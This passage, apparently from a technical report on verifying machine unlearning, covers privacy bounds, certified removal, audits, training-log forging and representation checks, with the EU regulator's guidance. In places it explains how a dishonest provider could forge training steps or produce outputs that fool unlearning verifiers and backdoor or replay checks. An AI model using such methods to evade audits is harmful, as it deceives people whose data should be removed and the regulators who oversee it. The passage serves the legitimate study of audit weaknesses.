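For example, S could be the set of models that answer "penicillin" when someone asks about Hale's allergy. If 2% of retrained models give that answer, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 5.4% of unlearned models can give it. If every retrained model names her as the bakery's owner, every unlearned model can too, however small ε is.

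Now let S be the models that an attack flags as former users of the forget set. The attack's true positive rate, or power, is the share of unlearned models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of retrained models it flags. The definition then gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This applies to every attack on the unlearned model, including altered inputs and further training. It doesn't cover an attacker who also kept the old model's predictions.

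Turning the inequality round gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate].

With δ = 0, an attack that flags 30% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones shows that ε is at least ln 30, or 3.4. If it flags 1.2% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones, ε is at least 0.18, but it could be 5 or 500, because a different attack might separate the two kinds of model perfectly. An attacker who tosses a coin will always get a lower bound of 0, even if the company has unlearned nothing.

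Balanced accuracy also gives a lower bound on ε. It is the average of the share of unlearned models and the share of retrained models that an attack classifies correctly. If balanced accuracy is b and δ is 0, the two halves of the definition together give ε ≥ ln[b/(1 − b)]. An accuracy of 55% means that ε is at least 0.20, and 80% means that it is at least 1.39. The bound depends on how strong the attack is as well as on the model. If a common membership attack scores 54% and U-LiRA scores 60% on the same models, the first gives a bound of 0.16 and the second gives 0.41.

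A value of ε also means little without δ. If the company set δ to 0.29, even the attack that flags 30% of one group and 1% of the other would be compatible with ε = 0. Researchers often set δ to about 1 in 100,000, so that it covers only very rare outcomes.

### What sampling error does to the bound

A tester can get a valid bound from a limited number of models by using the low end of a confidence interval for the true positive rate and the high end of one for the false positive rate. The last column of the table gives the resulting bound for 1,000 models of each kind, with δ = 0 and at least 95% confidence overall.

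| True positive rate | False positive rate | Bound if the rates are exact | Bound from 1,000 models of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 3.40 | 2.70 |
| 1.2% | 1% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The number of models also limits how large a bound the tester can prove. If an attack classified all 2,000 models correctly, she could still show only that ε is at least about 5.6, because the true false positive rate might be as high as 0.37%. The largest provable bound in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) was about 10.2, with 200,000 test points.

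More data brings the lower bound closer to the value that this attack would give if its error rates were known exactly. But it doesn't turn the lower bound into an upper bound, because the definition covers every possible set S and the attack tests only one.

### When failure does certify

A failed attack would be enough if someone had proved that no attack could do better. The largest possible gap between an attack's true and false positive rates is the total variation distance,

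TV = the maximum over all S of |Pr[U ∈ S] − Pr[R ∈ S]|,

and the best attack has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. If that accuracy is 50%, then TV is 0 and the unlearned and retrained models have exactly the same distribution. If it is 55%, TV is 0.10, which proves (0, 0.10)-indistinguishability.

As with membership attacks on many customers, an accuracy of 55% can correspond to very different risks. If unlearning leaves an obvious trace in one run out of ten and otherwise works perfectly, the best attack has 55% accuracy, and δ must be at least 0.10 however large ε is. Suppose instead that the models differ only in one number, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0.25 after unlearning and 0 after retraining. The best attack again has about 55% accuracy, but the models satisfy the definition with ε = 1 and δ of about 3 in a million. To tell these cases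 apart, a verifier needs the best attack's true positive rate at every false positive rate, not just its accuracy.

She would also need to know both distributions to prove that an attack is the best possible. They are easy to know for one number with normal noise, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a large network's parameters after training. U-LiRA estimates a small part of that distribution.

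A proof can instead cover a limited class of attacks. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) erases a concept, such as grammatical gender, from a model's representations. It changes them as little as possible while making their average the same for inputs with and without the concept. Any linear predictor then has the same average score on both groups. Under a convex measure of error, such as the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise, replacing all its scores with that average can't increase the error. So no linear predictor can have a lower error than the best one that ignores the representation.

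Nonlinear attacks may still succeed. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 0 for every text without the concept and equally often −1 or 1 for texts with it. Both groups average 0, so LEACE's proof applies, yet an attacker who squares the number can identify the concept every time. Even a cut-off at 0.5 is right 75% of the time if the groups are equally common. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex measures of error, and accuracy isn't one. The guarantee is therefore narrower than "no linear classifier can recover the concept" suggests. It also applies to a concept in the representations, not to the influence of a forget set.

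*The Unseen Threat* describes another limited certificate. The researchers choose a readout, such as accuracy or the result of a membership attack, and compare its distribution for unlearned and retrained models. If they can prove that the distributions are close, every attack that uses only this readout must do badly. An attack that uses other information about the model might still succeed.

### Proving an upper bound for linear models

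Certified unlearning avoids the search for the best attack by controlling how the company produces the model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed an early method for linear classifiers. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + bᵀw,

where ℓ is the error on each of the n examples, λ sets a penalty on large weights, and b is random noise. The error function must be convex, which together with the penalty gives the whole expression a single lowest point. The method works as follows:

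1. The company draws b from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and trains the model, before anyone asks for a deletion.
2. When Hale asks it to delete an example, the company calculates Δ, the example's contribution to the slope of the expression at the current weights w*, and H, the curvature of what remains without her example.
3. It changes the weights to w* + H⁻¹Δ. This is a Newton update, which treats the expression as a perfect quadratic bowl and jumps straight to the bottom.
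4. It calculates an upper limit on the residual, the slope that remains at the new weights. After exact retraining, the slope would be zero.
5. It adds this limit to those from earlier deletions. If the total exceeds σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the company retrains from scratch.

The noise is necessary even if the residual is tiny. Suppose only Hale's photograph has a certain feature. A model retrained without it would give that feature a weight of exactly zero, so a weight of 0.0001 would reveal that the photograph was in the training data. The noise hides such traces because, when the residual is small, retraining with a slightly different b would have produced exactly the same model. If σ is large compared with the residual, both values of b are almost equally likely. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, σ must be at least 4.4 times the limit on the total residual.

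For logistic regression, the residual after one deletion is at most 1/[λ²(n − 1)]. Doubling the data roughly halves this bound, and halving λ quadruples it. For least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the residual is zero and the company doesn't need to add noise.

In a test on a million photographs of scenes, the guarantee lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. A company can use this method for Hale's request only if it added the noise during training. The classifier in the test used features from a network trained on other, public data. If that network had been trained on Hale's photographs, the linear classifier's certificate wouldn't cover their influence on the network.

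*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, one Newton update needed so much noise that the noise also damaged what the model had learned from the retain set. Two updates needed much less noise.

The choice of λ can break the guarantee too. Companies often choose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) gives an example in which the data consists of nine values of −0.1 and one of 10, and the model estimates their average. The penalty can be either zero or so large that the estimate is always 0. Cross-validation chooses the large penalty when the 10 is included, but would choose no penalty without it, and the estimate would then be −0.1. The Newton update keeps the old penalty, so the estimate stays at 0 and still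 depends on the deleted value.

Guo and colleagues' theorem remains correct, because it compares the model with one retrained using the same λ. But a company that repeated its whole procedure would have chosen a different λ. It could avoid the problem by choosing λ with data that nobody can ask it to delete.

### What a certificate for a neural network costs

A neural network's error function usually isn't convex, so a Newton update may not bring the model close to the retrained one. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that certified methods for such networks typically use noisy fine-tuning instead. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) devised a version that needs no assumptions about the error function. They shrink the parameter vector, if necessary, so that its size is at most C₀. Then they train on the retain set for T steps, limiting the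 size of each gradient to C₁ and adding random noise at every step.

The shrinking ensures that the original and retrained models start at most 2C₀ apart. Each noisy step makes it harder to tell which one the company started from, and no step uses the forget set. In the simplest case, the noise needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T),

where γ is the size of each training step. Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed per step, up to T = C₀/(γC₁). Afterwards the company can train normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee.

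The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, not with an ordinary retrained one. It doesn't guarantee that either model is useful, since a procedure that replaced the model with random numbers would achieve ε = 0. When ε is 1 and δ is 0, the definition allows an attack with a balanced accuracy of 73%.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random tenth of the data each time. On CIFAR-10, a network with 20,000 parameters reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. In another experiment, they applied the method only to the last layers of a larger network pretrained on public data. That network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining, so certified unlearning saved very little computation.

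The method may damage larger networks much more, because noise in every parameter adds up. Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover during 300 steps of further training.

They also explain why such a broad guarantee is hard to combine with speed. The guarantee covers any starting point, including a network with random parameters. Suppose the procedure fails to reach good accuracy only 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model. With ε = 1, it can then fail at most about 14% of the time when it starts from random parameters, which would make it a fast way to train a model from scratch. If no such fast method exists, the procedure can't be both reliably accurate and much faster than retraining.

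Dolgova and Stich add noise to one block of parameters at a time and replace the worst-case distance between the two starting models with an estimate. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, their model reached 83.4% accuracy on new pictures in under a minute. Retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%.

The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs, where one run in each pair leaves out some of the data. Even if the company uses the largest distance among the ten, the next pair will exceed it about one time in eleven, far more often than the δ of 0.00001 in the paper's experiments. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the models are as close as assumed, so part of the upper bound now depends on a measurement.

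### Using attacks to find faulty proofs and code

A proof applies only if the company's code does what the proof assumes. If an attack shows that ε is larger than the certified value, the proof, the code or the assumptions must contain an error. Researchers have found errors this way in differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the distribution of trained models.

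Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested a published system for recognising handwritten digits with a claimed privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 with one mislabelled digit added. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the extra digit and 174 of the others. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79.

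The program had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise far too small. A test with just 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim. Tramèr and colleagues add that a failed attack with this digit wouldn't have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible digit.

Experiments with known bugs confirm that an audit can miss a real fault. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program that added too little noise for its claimed ε of 1.27. The paper's best audit detected the violation when the true ε was 1.57, while less sensitive audits missed it even at 2.17. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected another bug at every setting it tried, whereas an earlier audit missed it at larger claimed values of ε. Such errors are common enough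 that *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a tool for locating them in code.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted these audits to unlearning. They divide some of the data into batches, train the model on a random half of the batches, and then unlearn that half. The auditor guesses which batches the model was trained on, and a formula converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, with δ = 0. The table gives the bounds for three approximate methods on small photographs and on text from Shakespeare's plays.

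| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training in reverse on the forget set, then normally on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The first method's proof covers only convex error functions, which these networks don't have, and the audit showed that its guarantee doesn't hold for them. However, the lower bound of 142.5 depends heavily on setting δ to 0. With δ = 0.00001, the same argument couldn't support a lower bound above about 11.5, though that would still refute a claim of ε = 1.

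The last row shows why a low score can't certify a method. Reverse training hasn't been proven to unlearn data, and the CIFAR-100 result suggests that it does so badly, yet it scored almost zero on Shakespeare.

The audit also gave a lower bound on ε of about 0 for a variant of Koloskova and colleagues' certified method, even when the certificate guaranteed only that ε was at most 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues, two of whom helped design that method, ask whether this reflects good unlearning or a weak audit. They used only six large batches because smaller ones made the auditor's guesses too unreliable. The attack did fail, but with six batches and 100 test runs, their formula can't give a bound above about 3.2 even if every guess is right, so the audit could never have shown that ε was anywhere near 100,000.

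Hale can't run an audit like this herself, because the auditor has to choose the training data, train at least 60 models, and run unlearning on each. Only the company, or someone with its code and enough computing power, can do that.

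## What can the training record show that attacks on the finished model cannot?

An auditor with access to the company's code and training records can examine how it produced the new model, instead of attacking the result. Training on different data can lead to the same parameters, so the parameters alone can't show which data produced them. For this reason, Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the only claim about unlearning anyone can audit is that the company followed a particular procedure.

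In the simplest case, two records are identical. Suppose Ruth Hale and her business partner uploaded the same photograph of a loaf with the same label. A training step makes the same change to the parameters whichever copy it uses. When Hale withdraws her copy, the company could replace it with her partner's throughout its training log and keep the model. Anyone who repeated the steps in the edited log would get the same model, and nobody could tell from the parameters whose copy the company had used.

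Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When one friend wants her brick back, they ask whether the builder could give her an identical, unused brick lent by another friend and leave the castle alone. The loaf picture is a harder case because the company trained on both copies and has no spare. If training made 100 passes through the data, the company used the picture 200 times. Retraining without one copy would have used it only 100 times, and the new model would probably have memorized it less firmly. The edited log also lists the partner's copy twice in every pass, which looks odd. But the paper's definition of a valid log doesn't restrict the order of the data or how often each example appears, so a verifier applying it would accept the log.

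### From identical records to similar ones

Most records have no exact duplicate, but a company may be able to find a good enough substitute. A standard training step is

w′ = w − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(w, xᵢ),

where w and w′ are the parameters before and after the step, η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch, and ∇ℓ(w, xᵢ) is the gradient of the error on example xᵢ. If the company replaces one example x with another example z, the resulting parameters change by

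(η/b) ‖∇ℓ(w, x) − ∇ℓ(w, z)‖.

With η = 0.01 and b = 1,000, replacing one gradient with another at a distance of 1 would change the result by only 0.00001. A verifier has to tolerate some difference, because repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same answer. If her tolerance is above 0.00001, this substitute passes.

Thudi and colleagues call such substitution "forging". They tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits by looking for batches that left out a chosen example but led to nearly the same parameters. With batches of 1,000, the parameters differed by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. They tested a sample of training steps, whereas a company would have to forge every step that used the withdrawn record.

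The paper also proves that forgeable datasets exist for any tolerance above zero. Averages over very large batches all approach the same value, so the batches become interchangeable. The probability that a batch's update differs from that value by more than ε is at most σ²/(bε²), where b is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the update from a single example. But if σ is 0.01 and ε is 0.00001, this bound falls below 1 only for batches of more than a million examples. The theorem therefore shows that a company could have a forgeable dataset, but it doesn't establish that Hale's company has one.

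Thudi and colleagues conclude that a definition of unlearning based on parameters contradicts itself, since the same model could count as both unlearned and not. This is a good objection to inferring unlearning from a single set of parameters, but a weaker one to (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which compares how often two procedures produce each possible model. A company that always keeps its old model can fail that definition even if a retraining run could, by chance, have produced the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but point out that someone still has to check that the company used one.

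### How hard is substitution in practice?

The danger to a real audit depends mostly on the verifier's tolerance. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) sets it to zero. The paper gives conditions under which no other data could have led to exactly the recorded parameters, and these can be checked quickly during training. Every checkpoint (saved set of parameters) the researchers sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classified as forgeable. They add that small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data. However, it can identify the picture but not whose copy the company used, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over the loaf.

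In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider zero tolerance unrealistic unless the verifier has the original hardware and software. They measured how much honest repetitions of a step differ and compared this with the errors that existing forging methods leave. For a digit classifier like the one in the original experiments, honest repetitions differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one, so a forged step with an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out.

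The table gives the size of the forging errors relative to the largest honest error. The bfloat16 format stores numbers with fewer digits, and developers often use it to speed up training.

| What the company has to replace | Number format | Forging error compared with honest error |
|---|---|---|
| A whole batch | Standard 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| A whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
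| One example in a batch | Standard 32-bit or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | About the same, or up to 10 times larger |

The last row is the closest to an ordinary deletion request, where one person withdraws one record, and forging is hardest to detect in this case. The company still has to replace the record every time it appears in the log. Substitution works best once the model's error on the record is small, because the record then has little effect on the training step. Early in training, the error is usually large and good substitutes are scarce, so a verifier should check early steps.

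A verifier may still have trouble choosing a tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe one who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on her own processor and sets her limit there. An honest company that trained on a different processor could differ from her result by 10⁻⁶ and fail the test. If she raised the limit to 10⁻⁶ so that the company would pass, she might also accept some forged steps.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under mild assumptions, the volume of possible substitute data whose gradient is within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound ten billion times smaller. They infer that a forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle notice.

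But a company can search for substitutes rather than pick them at random from all possible data, and it may already have a photograph much like Hale's. If the other examples in a batch of 1,000 stay the same, the substitute's gradient only has to match the original's to within 1,000ε. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid data with exactly the right gradient may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. As with attacks on a finished model, the failure of existing forging methods doesn't rule out better ones.

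### When the history is not what matters

One objection to this argument is that Hale may care less about the model's history than about what the model reveals. If other people's photographs could have produced the same model, it may contain little that is specific to hers. Thudi and colleagues similarly suggest that forging works when a training run is close to average, and that such a run may leak less about individual records.

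This is reassuring if the substitution is exact, but less so if each step only has to match within a tolerance. A verifier who checks steps separately starts each time from the recorded parameters, so she never sees the small differences add up as they did in the company's model. A hundred passes over the file that mentions Hale's allergy could have taught the model the word "penicillin", even if each step looked as though some other file might have produced it.

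A perfect training record wouldn't answer the objection either. A model retrained exactly without Hale's file can still name her as the bakery's owner. Chourasia and Shah (2022) add that retraining may not protect even the deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Suppose twenty customers agree to withdraw their photographs if the model recognises Hale's loaf. It does, so they withdraw them, and Hale then withdraws hers too. The company retrains without any of these photographs. Someone who knows about the agreement and can tell that the twenty customers' photographs are missing learns something about how the old model treated hers.

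Hale therefore needs the training record if the company promised to remove her file's influence, but she needs tests of the model if the company promised that nobody could recover her allergy.

### What each kind of record proves

The table compares the main kinds of evidence about the procedure.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The forget set had no role in training the new model | The company's account of the data and the run | A complete training run |
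| Sharded training (SISA) | The same, after retraining only the affected shards | The company's account of which record went into which shard | Retraining those shards, and often lower accuracy |
| Logged training steps | The listed data leads from each checkpoint to the next, within a tolerance | That the company used the listed data | Storing checkpoints and repeating steps |
| Trusted hardware | Certain code ran on certain data | The chip's maker, the code and the source of the data | Running the training in a protected environment |
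| Cryptographic proof | The same, without trusting the hardware | The cryptography, the code and the source of the data | Computing the proof |

The first two rows describe good ways to unlearn data, but a customer has only the company's word that it used them. SISA may also leak deleted information over a series of releases, a risk that full retraining avoids. SISA reuses the models from the shards it doesn't retrain, and Chourasia and Shah warn that methods which save partial results to speed up later deletions can leak information in this way.

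Training logs let someone check a company's claim that it has deleted a record from its model. Researchers first proposed these logs, under the name "proof of learning", to help a model's owner show that someone had stolen it. A thief who has only the finished model would struggle to invent a plausible training history. Thudi and colleagues point out that a company pretending to delete a record would find this much easier, because it has the real history and needs to change only the steps that used the record.

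Logs also take up a lot of space. Suppose the training made 100 passes of 50 steps each. One checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 16 gigabytes, so saving one for each of the 5,000 steps would take 80 terabytes. A verifier who repeated every step would have to do as much computation as the original training, but she could check a random sample instead. Suppose the company forged the 100 steps that used Hale's record, or 2% of the total, and each forged step would fail inspection. She would miss them all about 13% of the time if she checked 100 steps, and less than 1% of the time if she checked 230. Checking more steps won't help if the forged ones fall within her tolerance.

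Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can remove the need for a tolerance. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* describes an example of each. In the hardware example, Weng and colleagues use Intel's SGX, a protected area of a processor that runs code the computer's owner can't alter unnoticed. But SGX protects work on the main processor, and developers train most large models on graphics processors.

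Eisenhofer and colleagues give the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning and implement it with SNARKs and hash chains. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation ran correctly, and a verifier can check it without repeating the computation. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a company can't change an old entry without anyone noticing.

Some proofs are also "zero-knowledge", which means they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. This is useful here because an ordinary log would show the verifier every other customer's photographs. But *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) reports that general-purpose systems take impractically long to produce a proof of training, and proposes a more specialised design. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers a zero-knowledge framework for unlearning that also tries to prevent both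 exact and approximate forging.

This evidence is only as reliable as the list of data it starts from. The list might include a second copy of Hale's file under another name, and even a flawless proof that the company trained on the listed data would not show that it left the file out. Thudi and colleagues therefore call for controls on where the data comes from as well as on the computation.

Choices the company makes outside the recorded computation also matter. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* reports that dishonest providers could pass both backdoor checks and checks that replay the training, while keeping the influence of the data they claimed to remove. A verifier could make this harder by having the company fix its list of retained data before she chooses the random starting point and the order of the examples. The company would then have to retrain from that starting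 point and couldn't reuse its old log.

### Checking the model's internal representations

Many companies won't have kept the necessary records, so a verifier may have only the old model and the new one. Comparing the two models' outputs isn't enough if the company is dishonest. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, report that providers could produce outputs that satisfied verifiers in about 97% of cases without changing the model's internal representations.

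They propose checking the representations instead. The verifier runs both models on the forget set, on an equal number of retained examples, and on a separate reference set. She then measures four kinds of change:

- which of the model's internal units respond most strongly to each example;
- how far the example's representation has turned from its old direction;
- how many of its nearest neighbours in the reference set are different;
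- how much less closely it resembles reference examples with the same label.

For the third measure, suppose an example had ten nearest neighbours before unlearning and keeps four of them afterwards. The two sets of ten contain 16 different neighbours, so the overlap is 4/16 and the change is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Any further training changes a model's representations, so the verifier subtracts the average change on the retained examples from the average change on the forget set. She then shuffles examples between the two groups many times to find out how large a gap can arise by chance. The company passes if the second-largest of the four gaps, after adjustment for its usual variation, exceeds the limit set by the shuffles, so a large change on only one measure isn't enough.

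The researchers tested the check on three image datasets and six unlearning methods, including full retraining and SISA. Its accuracy was 98.9% for requests to remove a whole class and 94.9% for requests to remove selected examples. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. On a small network it took about four seconds, compared with 91 for *TruVRF*, which examines gradients.

These accuracy figures measure how well the check detects that an unlearning method ran, not whether the forget set's influence is gone. For example, the check accepted about 95% of models from which SCRUB had unlearned selected examples, although Hayes and colleagues found that a strong membership attack could still identify many examples after SCRUB. The check also rejected about 4% of models that a provider had honestly retrained without selected examples.

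The check also often accepted partial unlearning. When the provider unlearned only 75% of the data in the request, the check accepted the model 84% of the time for classes and 65% of the time for selected examples. When the provider instead trained the model further on the forget set with the correct labels, which strengthens the knowledge, the check accepted about 3% of the models for classes and 7% for selected examples.

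Small requests are likely to be harder to verify. In the main experiments, a request to remove selected examples covered a tenth of the training data, or about 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. Hale has 120 photographs, and an average over 120 has about six times the sampling error of an average over 5,000. Even exact retraining without a few ordinary photographs may also barely change the representations.

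The check also depends on what Zhou and colleagues call a faithful runtime, meaning software that reports the submitted model's real internal activity. If the company controls that software, it could make the software report false activity. The check also does not establish that customers receive the model the verifier examined. She would need something like trusted hardware to be sure that the reports are real or that customers receive the same model.

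Zhou and colleagues argue that a company would find it expensive to build a model that passes this check without unlearning. But their inequality shows only that passing both this check and an output check costs at least as much as passing the output check alone, which would be true even if the extra cost were tiny. They also suggest that a company trying to cheat would first have to carry out the real unlearning to know what to imitate, but this applies only to the most direct way of cheating. Their main experiments don't include a company that designs a model specifically to pass this check.

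### What regulators ask for

Few customers could afford to verify a company's training themselves, and Thudi and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them. In Europe, the most relevant guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, so that data protection law no longer applies to the model itself.

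The opinion requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The standard concerns what people can recover, not whether a particular file influenced the parameters. An answer that revealed Hale's bakery could therefore count against a model even if the company had retrained it perfectly without her file.

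The Board treats resistance to attacks as relevant but limited evidence. It tells authorities to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a company's tests, and mentions membership inference, reproduction of training data and attempts to reconstruct it. It also says that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. This is much more cautious than the surveys that treat a failed attack as proof of unlearning.

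The Board gives documentation a larger role, expecting companies to record how they selected and prepared the data, what they did during training to make identification less likely, and how they tested the result. If an authority can't confirm from these records and its own assessment that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that reports only a list of failed attacks on Hale's data would be taking a legal risk, even if nobody ever recovered her allergy. The opinion sets no threshold for an insignificant likelihood, so authorities will have to decide that case by case.
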